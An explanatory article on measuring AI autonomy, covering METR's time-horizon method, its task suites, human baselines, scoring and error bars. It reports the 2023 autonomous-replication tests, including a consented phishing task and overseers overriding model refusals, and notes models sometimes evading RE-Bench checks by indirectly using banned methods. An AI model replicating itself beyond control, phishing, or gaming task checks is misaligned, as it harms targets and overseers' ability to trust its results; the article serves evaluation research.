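# Measuring general autonomy of AI models against domain-specific capability profiles

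## What general autonomy and a capability profile are

General autonomy is the ability of an AI system to complete long, varied tasks in many fields without human help. To measure it, evaluators give a system tasks from several fields, or domains, such as software engineering, research and computer security, and count how often it succeeds. They can report the results for each domain separately, as a capability profile, or combine them into one score. The choice matters because results differ a great deal between domains. A single score can hide a skill in which the system excels, or make the system look fit for work at which it mostly fails.

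David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, described the pattern in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview recorded in September 2025. Models could by then solve International Math Olympiad problems that very few people can solve, he said, and they still often fell over on errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Models have improved a lot since, and the unevenness is still there. METR's results of November 2026 come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on them, some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models did worse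 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is wider still in the physical world: *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks, at a time when scores on software benchmarks were soaring. (Household robots and coding agents are different systems, so that figure is about the field more than about any one model.)

People still want a single number, and the Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors poring over one METR chart for signs that progress is speeding up or tapering off. The chart plots each model's time horizon, which Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic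 released in February 2026. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the tasks behind the figure are well-defined, self-contained and easy to check, and that much of what people do at work is none of these. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the model can do a long day's work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart covers software development and gives no information about general intelligence.

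METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models as an outside party. It accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the companies that make these models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, including hacking. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Marcus calls a broader measure than METR's chart.

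### Models, agents and tasks

A model here is usually a large language model, a trained neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. A model cannot open a file or send an email on its own, but an agent can. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition, and even the big developers differ: OpenAI emphasizes that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The definition from Feng and colleagues suits measurement best because it assumes nothing about how independent or capable the agent is.

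What turns a model into an agent is the scaffold (also "harness"), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out a simple version of the loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that states the goal and the available actions.
2. The model writes out its next action, often after some reasoning in text.
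3. The scaffold parses that text and executes the action, for instance by running a command on a virtual machine or opening a web page.
4. It adds the action and the outcome to the prompt, and the loop starts again, until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck.

Any test score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, since developers often do not disclose its inner workings and users never interact with the bare model anyway. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that the intelligence a test attributes to a model then depends on the scaffold, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

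A task consists of instructions, a starting environment and a rule for what counts as success. A domain is a field of work from which evaluators draw tasks, and a task suite is all the tasks used in a measurement. To give the scores a scale, evaluators also collect a human baseline, which is the time or success rate of people who attempt the same tasks. The comparison depends heavily on who these people are. METR looks for people with reasonable expertise in the area because, Rein told AXRP, a random person off the street would not be doing these tasks in real life. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. An agent that writes mediocre database code would beat nearly everyone in that sample but lose to most of METR's programmers.

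Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. The 2023 experiments used a crude form of it. When GPT-4 or Claude refused a task, the human overseers would replace the refusal with a sentence in which the model undertook to make a plan, then let it continue, because they were testing whether the agents could do the tasks, not whether they were inclined to. Kinniment and colleagues still warned that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a model, because someone else could fine-tune it, write a better scaffold or build it better tools. A failed test shows that one agent failed under one set-up, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model could do.

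### Autonomy as ability and as permission

The word "autonomy" has a second use that has little to do with test scores. Feng and colleagues use it for the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement. This is a design decision, a permission, and developers can set it high or low for the same agent. They distinguish five levels by the role left to the user, and illustrate them with one agent, one set of tools and one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States):

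- With the user as operator, the user plans the work and the agent offers search queries or summaries along the way.
- With the user as collaborator, the two share a plan, split the work and can take over from each other.
- With the user as consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work but asks for preferences and direction.
- With the user as approver, the agent comes back only when something blocks it, such as a missing password, or when an action needs sign-off.
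- With the user as observer, the agent does everything, and the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

The agent is equally skilled in all five cases. Even an agent that can only call a calculator may run all day in the background without supervision. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), earlier separated capability from autonomy in a similar way. Greater capability unlocks higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose whether to use those levels.

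General autonomy is about ability, but permission still matters when measuring it, because a test has to fix how much help the agent gets. METR-style tests give the agent almost no help and vary the task. Feng and colleagues instead propose an "assisted evaluation" that keeps the task fixed and varies the help. The agent first works alone. If it misses a set success rate, a standby user starts to give approvals, then advice, and so on up to close involvement. The result is the least help with which the agent reaches that rate. This requires more testing, up to five rounds per agent, but it identifies agents that need only a little help to succeed. For example, an agent that can earn money only if a person clicks "approve" once would fail a zero-help test, even though in practice it poses nearly the same risk as an agent that can earn money unaided.

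### Depth and breadth

Ability has two dimensions, which Morris and colleagues named performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. They graded performance in five levels: "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (90th), "Exceptional" (99th) and "Superhuman". They also classified systems as narrow or general. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman and narrow, and the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging and general.

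A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so its best results don't affect the rating. The language models of 2023 were already "Competent" at short essays and simple code, but were rated "Emerging" overall because they had not reached "Competent" on most other tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore suggested that a model's documentation spell out its mixture of levels, which amounts to a capability profile. They did not settle which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, and their two columns, narrow and general, have no category for a system that is good at a third of all tasks. Later work partly addresses this. For example, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sorts agents into graded levels of generality.

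The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in 2026 follows on from "Levels of AGI" and centres on a capability profile. The profile covers ten cognitive faculties, eight of them basic (perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions) and two composite (problem solving and social cognition). For each faculty, the evaluator calculates the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on even one faculty to struggle in at least some real-world settings.

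However, a profile by faculty does not show directly whether an agent can do a task in a given domain. Fixing a security hole, for example, takes memory, reasoning and planning all at once. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that cognitive tests cannot replace end-to-end tests on the work the system is meant to do. For questions about autonomous work, a profile by domain is more direct, and a profile by faculty may help to explain the domain profile.

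### What an average hides

Take two invented models and their success rates in five domains, each with equal weight.

| Domain | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 60% | 95% |
| Security | 60% | 80% |
| Data analysis | 60% | 60% |
| Research planning | 60% | 40% |
| Office administration | 60% | 25% |
| **Average performance** | 60% | 60% |
| **Peak performance** | 60% | 95% |
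| **Weakest result** | 60% | 25% |

The models have the same average, but their breadth, in Morris and colleagues' sense, depends on the success threshold. Model A reaches 50% success in all five domains but 75% in none, while model B reaches 50% in three domains and 75% in two.

The tie also depends on weighting the domains equally. Model B averages 73% if software engineering gets half the total weight and the other domains split the rest evenly, but 47% if office administration gets that half instead. Model A stays at 60% in both cases. Leaving a domain out has the same effect as giving it no weight, so model B would average 78% on a suite with only the domains in the first three rows.

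METR's chart has drawn a similar complaint. Its tasks came mostly from software engineering, machine learning and security, partly because the dangers that worry METR depend on those skills and partly because a program can check the answers. Rein conceded on AXRP that the objection was legitimate, that developers concentrate on these domains and that results there overstate what models can do elsewhere. He replied that if the training methods are general, developers may be able to apply them to other work fairly easily. That is a forecast about how the profile will change, and it doesn't answer the objection to today's average.

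The two models also differ on jobs that mix domains. Suppose a job needs one success in each of the five domains, with no second tries, and success in one domain does not affect the odds in the next. Model A finishes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 of such jobs, about 8%. Model B finishes 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.25, a little under 5%. For a given average, the product is largest when all the rates are equal, so uneven rates always lower the share of these jobs a model finishes. On a job that needs only software engineering, model B does much better. A developer may use such comparisons to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. Which comparison should count depends on the danger in question.

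A profile has a similar weakness, because each row is itself an average over many tasks. Researchers call this fine-grained unevenness "jagged", a word that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes in phrasing or formatting can flip a result, and a model that is very good on average can still be hard to use productively if nobody can predict where it will fail. The paper cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and degraded it on others that looked similar. A score of 80% in security could therefore mean that a model succeeds four times in five on every kind of security task, or that it is near-perfect on most kinds and always fails on the rest. Finer rows would distinguish the two cases, but each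 row's score would be noisier because it would rest on fewer tasks. How many rows are worth having depends partly on whether scores in different domains are correlated, as they would be if a single general factor influenced them all.

### Where autonomy testing began

Evaluators first studied general autonomy because they worried about losing control of AI systems, not because they wanted a general measure of skill. In 2023 ARC Evals, later renamed METR, asked whether language-model agents could survive and spread by themselves. Existing benchmarks were little help, since they mostly consisted of short, self-contained exercises such as multiple-choice tests and programming contests. Kinniment and colleagues named the ability they wanted to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself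 on new machines, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another. They left out a system's ability to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) because they wanted the threshold to be useful even after somebody had leaked the weights. They worried that once copies could multiply outside human control, it would become much harder to put any limit on the harm.

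They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each one 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to get a real student's university login with a phishing email (the student had agreed, and the overseers intercepted the messages). The team believed every task was easier than replicating in the wild, so an agent that failed most of them was probably far from being able to replicate.

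The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing run, the agent took more than a hundred actions over more than a dozen subtasks, but based its email on research about a different person with the same name. The agents typically made plausible plans and carried out many steps competently, then hit a difficulty they did not get past. Despite these failures, the authors did not think the tests could rule out the ability in the next generation of models.

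Kinniment and colleagues picked tasks with different obstacles so that an improvement in one skill would not raise all the results at once. They published a grid of tasks and agents, in effect a small profile. A grid like that is hard to follow over the years, because models master the old tasks and evaluators have to write new ones. By 2025 METR wanted a single scale that could include both a model from 2019 and a model from 2025, which Rein called a Y-axis in an interview with AXRP. METR chose the time that a task takes a person.

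## How test tasks in engineering, research and security are built

A scale that runs from seconds to days needs tasks across that range and people who will be timed doing them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) built METR's first version of this scale from 170 tasks in the SWAA, HCAST and RE-Bench suites. A skilled person who is new to a task can do it from the written instructions, and a program marks the result. This format makes it practical to test many models on every task, but it also favours some skills over others.

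### One task, part by part

Fix Embedding is a RE-Bench task, a machine-learning problem meant to take an expert a working day. The designers took a language model and scrambled its embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent each piece of text. The agent has to recover as much of the model's original performance as it can, and it chooses the method. Rein told AXRP that one could fine-tune the damaged model or analyse it for clues to how the embeddings were scrambled.

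The agent works on a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, with whatever processors the task needs. It can run Python code and system commands, but METR gives it no task-specific hints. It also has a budget of time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff check after the runs whether the token budget was large enough. A capable agent can fail a task just because it ran out of tokens.

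When the agent finishes, a program measures the repaired model's loss, L, on a test set of web text. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The score is

log(L − 1.5)

which means that only the remaining distance above 1.5 counts. An agent that cuts the loss from 3.5 to 2.5 halves that distance. Going from 2.5 to 2.0 halves it again and earns the same credit, although the second cut is only half as large. The rule therefore keeps rewarding small gains late in the work.

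For the human baseline, experts had eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of those who spent between seven and nine hours. An agent that just misses the mark fails, as does one that repaired nothing. The mark is fairly demanding, since roughly half of the experts would fail if their scores were spread evenly around the average. The experts could also use AI tools, which may have raised the mark further.

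### Three suites for three lengths of task

The suites differ in much more than length.

| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | 66, in 5 families | 189, in 78 families (97 of them in the 2025 paper) | 7 |
| **Time for a skilled person** | 1 to 30 seconds | About 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours, fixed in advance |
| **Content** | Single steps in software work | Software, machine learning, security, general reasoning | Machine-learning research engineering |
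| **Baseliners** | METR staff, 3 or 4 attempts per task | 140 skilled people, 563 attempts | Contractors from the HCAST pool |
| **Scoring** | Right or wrong | 0 to 1, mostly pass or fail | Continuous, then pass or fail at the average human score |

SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) tests small decisions that programmers make at work. In one question, the test taker picks which of four files, including "credentials.txt" and "main.py", is most likely to contain a password. Others involve choosing which team should investigate an alert or filling in a missing word in a line of code. METR needed tasks this short to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. The question writers did not see how models performed while writing the questions, and they dropped five of the original 71 because more than one person answered them incorrectly.

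These questions test knowledge and recognition. An agent can't get sidetracked in a one-step task, and it can guess the right file a quarter of the time. The shortest tasks therefore measure something rather different from the longest ones, and Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates between SWAA and HCAST.

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute. In the shortest, the agent looks up a fact on Wikipedia. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write the script. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. The designers wanted realistic tasks more than very hard ones, and they expect people with a few years of experience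 in the field to complete most of them.

Each HCAST task belongs to a family of tasks that share a design, such as crosswords of different sizes. A model that can do one crossword can often do the next, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a later suite of about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with 1 to 20 tasks in each. Models typically get eight attempts at a task, because the same agent may pass on one run and fail on the next.

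METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so they don't end up in training data. *Think Fast* (2026) uses the public tasks, which fall into 11 families and include building a basic web server and answering questions about scientific papers stored on the machine.

RE-Bench comes closest to research. Besides Fix Embedding, its tasks include speeding up a training script, predicting the best settings for a large training run from much smaller ones, and turning GPT-2 into a useful chatbot, as judged by another language model. The agent has to form ideas, try them and decide when to stop. But the designers have already chosen the question and the number to improve, and choosing these is often the hard part of real research. All seven tasks are also alike in this respect, whereas the work inside an AI company is mixed. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour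 research tasks*, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing software for running models.

### Security puzzles and simulated networks

Most security tasks are capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking contests. The designers hide a short secret text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or machine, and the agent passes if it submits the flag. The scoring is very reliable because a program only has to compare two pieces of text and an agent is very unlikely to guess the flag. However, a plain puzzle gives no credit for partial progress and no penalty for an approach that any real defender would notice.

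A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines, laid out somewhat like an organisation's own. The agent starts at one point and has to reach an objective elsewhere through a chain of dependent steps. Evaluators can give a graded score, rather than a pass or fail, by counting the steps it completes. Solving a puzzle often takes one insight, but a range also requires the agent to keep track of what it has found and recover from dead ends over a long run. A range's realism depends heavily on its defences, because an agent doesn't have to avoid detection if nobody is watching the network and no alarm can end the run.

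Security tasks can also take people a long time for different reasons. Rein described one in which the agent gets an altered version of MD5, an old algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint, and has to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. He thought METR had only estimated how long this task takes people, and said it requires expertise more than long sequences of actions. A model that has learned from the research literature may already have much of that expertise, so success on this task is weaker evidence of persistence than success on a debugging task that takes people equally long.

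The mix of domains at each task length also matters. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR had only six tasks that take people two to four hours when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most were capture-the-flag puzzles, and the model solved none of the six. Anthropic may have been cautious about training it in hacking skills, though this is only the post's guess. The post also argues that a developer could raise a model's overall figure by training on security contests. With so few tasks, mostly from one domain, a weakness in security looks like a weakness at three-hour tasks in general.

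### Which skills the design rewards

Automatic scoring probably has the largest effect. Each task has to end in something a program can check, so the designers avoid work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this biases benchmarks towards cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science. One of the 2025 paper's main authors raised a further problem in a later note for METR. Developers can turn any task a program can grade into a training exercise, and they train models extensively on such exercises. To build a gradable test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities, METR would have to make more realistic exercises than the developers do, which is hard.

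The effect appears to be large, since METR found in follow-up work that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. The update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 goes some way toward human scoring. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including the evaluation-design task, which METR's researchers score themselves.

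The tasks are also self-contained, meaning everything the agent needs is in the instructions, in the supplied files or on the internet. This suits models because they have broad knowledge of tools and techniques and don't need to remember earlier meetings. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors and models some real repairs to make in METR's own code, the contractors got stuck on questions such as what a certain tool was, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the codebase. Self-contained tasks mostly remove the models' difficulty with context, but unfamiliar tools can still slow the contractors down.

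No task involves other people or other autonomous agents. The agent never has to negotiate, ask a client what they meant, or guess what a competitor will do. METR adds in its note that the suite has no back-and-forth between the agent and a human, so it can't be used to tell whether an AI with a very long time horizon could do a job alone or would need the feedback an employee gets from a manager. Lee observes that goals in real workplaces may change during a project, and that people may still disagree at the end about whether it was done well.

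Mistakes in these tasks do little damage, and the environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts. An agent can run broken code, read the error and try again, which rewards persistence and quick repair. Kwa and colleagues contrast this with chess, where a single blunder can ruin a game. They kept tasks forgiving partly to save money, because unforgiving ones would need more human attempts. Few HCAST tasks make the agent ration a scarce resource. Two that do, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", require it to guess a hidden function while rationing its probes. They were among the hardest for models of the tasks that take humans about as long, as one would expect if models do well elsewhere partly through trial and error.

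Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes and whether resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks even after the researchers controlled for task length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin thinks the 2025 paper should have emphasized the results on the messier half of its tasks. No model got above 30% on that half, which METR itself says is more like real work. He has a point about the level of ability, because the messier half is the better guide to what an agent can do in an office, though even those tasks are scored automatically and involve no colleagues. His argument is weaker for the speed of progress, because models improved at similar rates on both halves. Neither half includes the messiest work people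 do, so the comparison can't show that the trend holds for that work.

### Where the human times come from

For HCAST, METR hired people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or security to do the tasks. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, with the same instructions. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for success and speed. This set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, which is too much for SWAA, where a task may take only two seconds. METR's own staff therefore answered the SWAA questions in a custom web app that stopped timing as soon as they chose an answer.

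A task's rated length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest and would dominate an ordinary average. According to METR's note, ordinary averages are about 25% higher.

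The effect of leaving out failures is less certain. Only 286 of the 558 HCAST and RE-Bench attempts in the 2025 paper succeeded. If someone fails after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, at least for that person, so dropping the attempt makes the task look shorter. Kwa and colleagues dropped failures because many seemed to have little to do with difficulty. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons. But the researchers have less confidence in their ratings of the longer tasks, where the success rate was often below 50%, and think these ratings may be too low. When they analysed the baseliners as if they were a model, the human "time horizon" was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. They consider the 1.5-hour estimate artificially low.

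Timing only people who can do a task also hides how rare the skill is. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, compared multiplying two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Both take a few minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out in the hope of getting closer to something like agency, though he called this speculative. A domain full of short tasks that need expertise therefore looks easier on a time scale than it would on a scale of how many people can do the work.

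Many of the longest tasks have no measured human times. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks, using evidence such as informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. After METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Because these long tasks separate the strongest models from each other, the scale is least certain in the range of most interest. METR's note includes a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

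Estimates of how long tasks take people can be systematically wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, includes estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues found that their contractors took longer than estimated, especially on the easiest problems. The length of task that models could do doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with 143 days on METR's own suites for models from 2024. The researchers think the inaccurate estimates may partly explain the difference.

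Measured times are also biased, because the contractors don't know the project. In the experiment with METR's own code, the people who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another task was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did this in under five minutes and a contractor in about an hour and a half, while the models failed in all of about 30 runs. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

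Only four of the repairs had times from both groups, so the ratio is rough. It probably also overstates the gap for HCAST, whose designers tried to keep the need for context low. Even so, the contractors in a sample of 50 recordings spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time, so an agent that completes "two-hour tasks" may save them far less than two hours.

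### Objections to the baseliners

METR found its baseliners mainly through its staff's professional networks, and the 97 HCAST tasks in the 2025 paper had about three successful attempts each. Witkin also calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people with such similar backgrounds to all software engineers, let alone all humans. He finds it bizarre that METR paid people by the hour when it wanted to learn how fast they could work.

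The bonuses weaken Witkin's worry that hourly pay encouraged people to work slowly and so made the rated times too long. By Witkin's own account, people earned $50 to $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Success paid half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and beating everyone else paid the full rate times that average. On a task that averages two hours, someone on $100 an hour would get $100 for success and another $200 for being the fastest. Working an extra hour would bring in $100 but put the $200 at risk, and a contractor with other tasks waiting could earn the same wage by moving on. Kwa and colleagues saw the opposite problem, that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early so that they could move to tasks that paid better. Since METR leaves out failures, that would tend to make the rated times too short.

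The small sample is a more serious problem. METR concedes in its note that tasks have few baselines, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It argues that random errors in the rated times hardly change the long-run trend, because the times span a factor of roughly 10,000. When the researchers added noise to the times, the result barely changed. This is good support for the trend across all tasks, but it gives much less support to the figure for one model, and less still to the figure for a single domain, where there are fewer tasks over which errors can cancel out.

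Errors in task-length ratings may also differ between domains. METR's software baseliners had more experience than those in machine learning and security. If less experienced people work more slowly, security tasks get longer ratings than they would with baseliners as experienced as the software group. A model would then seem better at security, relative to software, than it is.

Witkin also worries that models have seen the answers. Public solutions exist for 64 HCAST tasks, about 34% of the total. He identified 35 of the 46 families in the 2025 paper and found that 11 had public solutions, while another 10 contained public tasks without public solutions. Memorised answers would raise scores on some tasks and not on others, which is a particular problem for a capability profile. The repairs to METR's own code offer a partial check, because no model could have seen them, and the results on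 them were roughly in line with the contractors' times. But a handful of repairs is too few to rule out a substantial effect on HCAST.

### When the task itself is broken

Even a perfect agent can fail a task if the scoring is wrong. SWE-bench Verified shows how much this can matter, even though its creators had filtered the problems to make sure each was well specified and could be checked by a program. The problems come from large open-source projects. The agent gets the code and a description of a fault, and it passes if its repair satisfies a set of tests.

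In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the full set of 500, so an agent that always wrote a correct repair, but never the particular one that the flawed tests accept, could score no more than about 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original repair can pass even a flawed test, so a higher score near the top of the scale may partly reflect better memory. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

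The harder SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 tasks in 2026 and found about 30% of them, or around 220, broken.

Faults on this scale can change the shape of a profile. Suppose a model solves 90% of sound tasks in both software engineering and data analysis. If 30% of the software tasks reject every honest solution and all the data tasks are sound, the model scores 63% in software and 90% in data analysis, so the profile shows a weakness that the model doesn't have. Faults can also raise scores when they let an agent get the points without doing the work. For example, one RE-Bench task bans certain programming methods, but models sometimes use them indirectly in a way that the automatic check misses. METR looks for such cases in its runs by keyword search, with language models and by hand, and several people review suspicious runs before it changes a score.

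METR also repaired its own suite in January 2026. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, together nearly a third of the suite, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to cheat. A few such faults have little effect on estimates of the tasks models complete half the time, but they matter for claims of very high reliability. If 2% of tasks are impossible to pass, no model can score above 98%, and METR's method would estimate a length of zero for the tasks any model completes 99% of the time.

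## How results on many tasks become one time horizon

Running a model on METR's suite produces a long table of passes and failures. Even a strong model fails some tasks that take people five minutes and passes some that take a day, so no single task length separates what it can do from what it can't. METR therefore fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time each task takes people, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

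### From runs to a curve

METR's staff first try the agent on a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. According to METR's tracker page, the agent then gets six independent runs at each task in the main suite, or about a thousand runs in all. (METR's note on modelling assumptions gives eight runs per task as the usual number.) Each run counts as a pass or a fail.

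The runs don't all count equally. Drew Nguyen and Fithian write METR's weight for a run as

1 / (n × √F)

where n is the number of runs the model had at that task and F is the number of tasks in the family. Dividing by n stops a task from counting more because METR ran it more often. The square root is a compromise. If tasks in a family were completely unrelated, each should count in full, and a family of 16 would get 16 times the weight of a single task. If they were really one task in 16 versions, the family should count once. METR's rule gives it four times the weight of a single task.

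METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of t changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

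The fitting program looks for the h and β that best match the results. Each run adds a penalty of −ln p if the agent passed and −ln(1 − p) if it failed, where p is the curve's predicted probability of a pass. If p is 90%, a pass adds about 0.1 and a failure adds 2.3, so a handful of surprising failures on short tasks can noticeably flatten the curve. The horizon depends on the results for every task, even those much shorter or longer than the horizon.

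### What 50% and 80% mean

Take a model with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, set the success probability to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so

β(log2 h − log2 t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386

Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, which means the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than an hour. Since 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. For any success rate q, the horizon is

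h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / β)

At 99% this formula gives 18 seconds for the same model. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The gap can be even larger for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These two numbers imply a slope of only about 0.4. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so someone who needed an agent to succeed four times in five would have seen little progress.

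A two-hour horizon at 50% could mean that the model always passes half of all two-hour tasks and always fails the other half, or that every two-hour task is a coin toss. METR says the truth is in between. It put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a coin toss, letting the agent try a second time would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%. If only the mixed third were coin tosses, the rate would rise to about 58%.

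The time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

### How METR gets its error bars

METR uses a bootstrap to see how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the tasks within each family and the runs at each task, then fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. METR draws families first because a model that succeeds at one task in a family tends to succeed at the others. Drawing only individual tasks would treat 16 near-copies as 16 independent pieces of evidence.

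The intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The interval reflects how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks, so it overstates how much the estimate would change if METR reran the model on the same tasks. It can also make two models look harder to rank than they are, because both attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy set would raise both estimates. The bootstrap does not cover errors that affect the whole suite, such as ratings for long tasks that are consistently too low.

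### A new suite and a different trend

METR replaced its original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) in January 2026. It removed and repaired faulty tasks and added 73 from HCAST, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its test runs from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI. It retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. It no longer had access to some of the others, and the oldest would have needed big changes to the scaffold.

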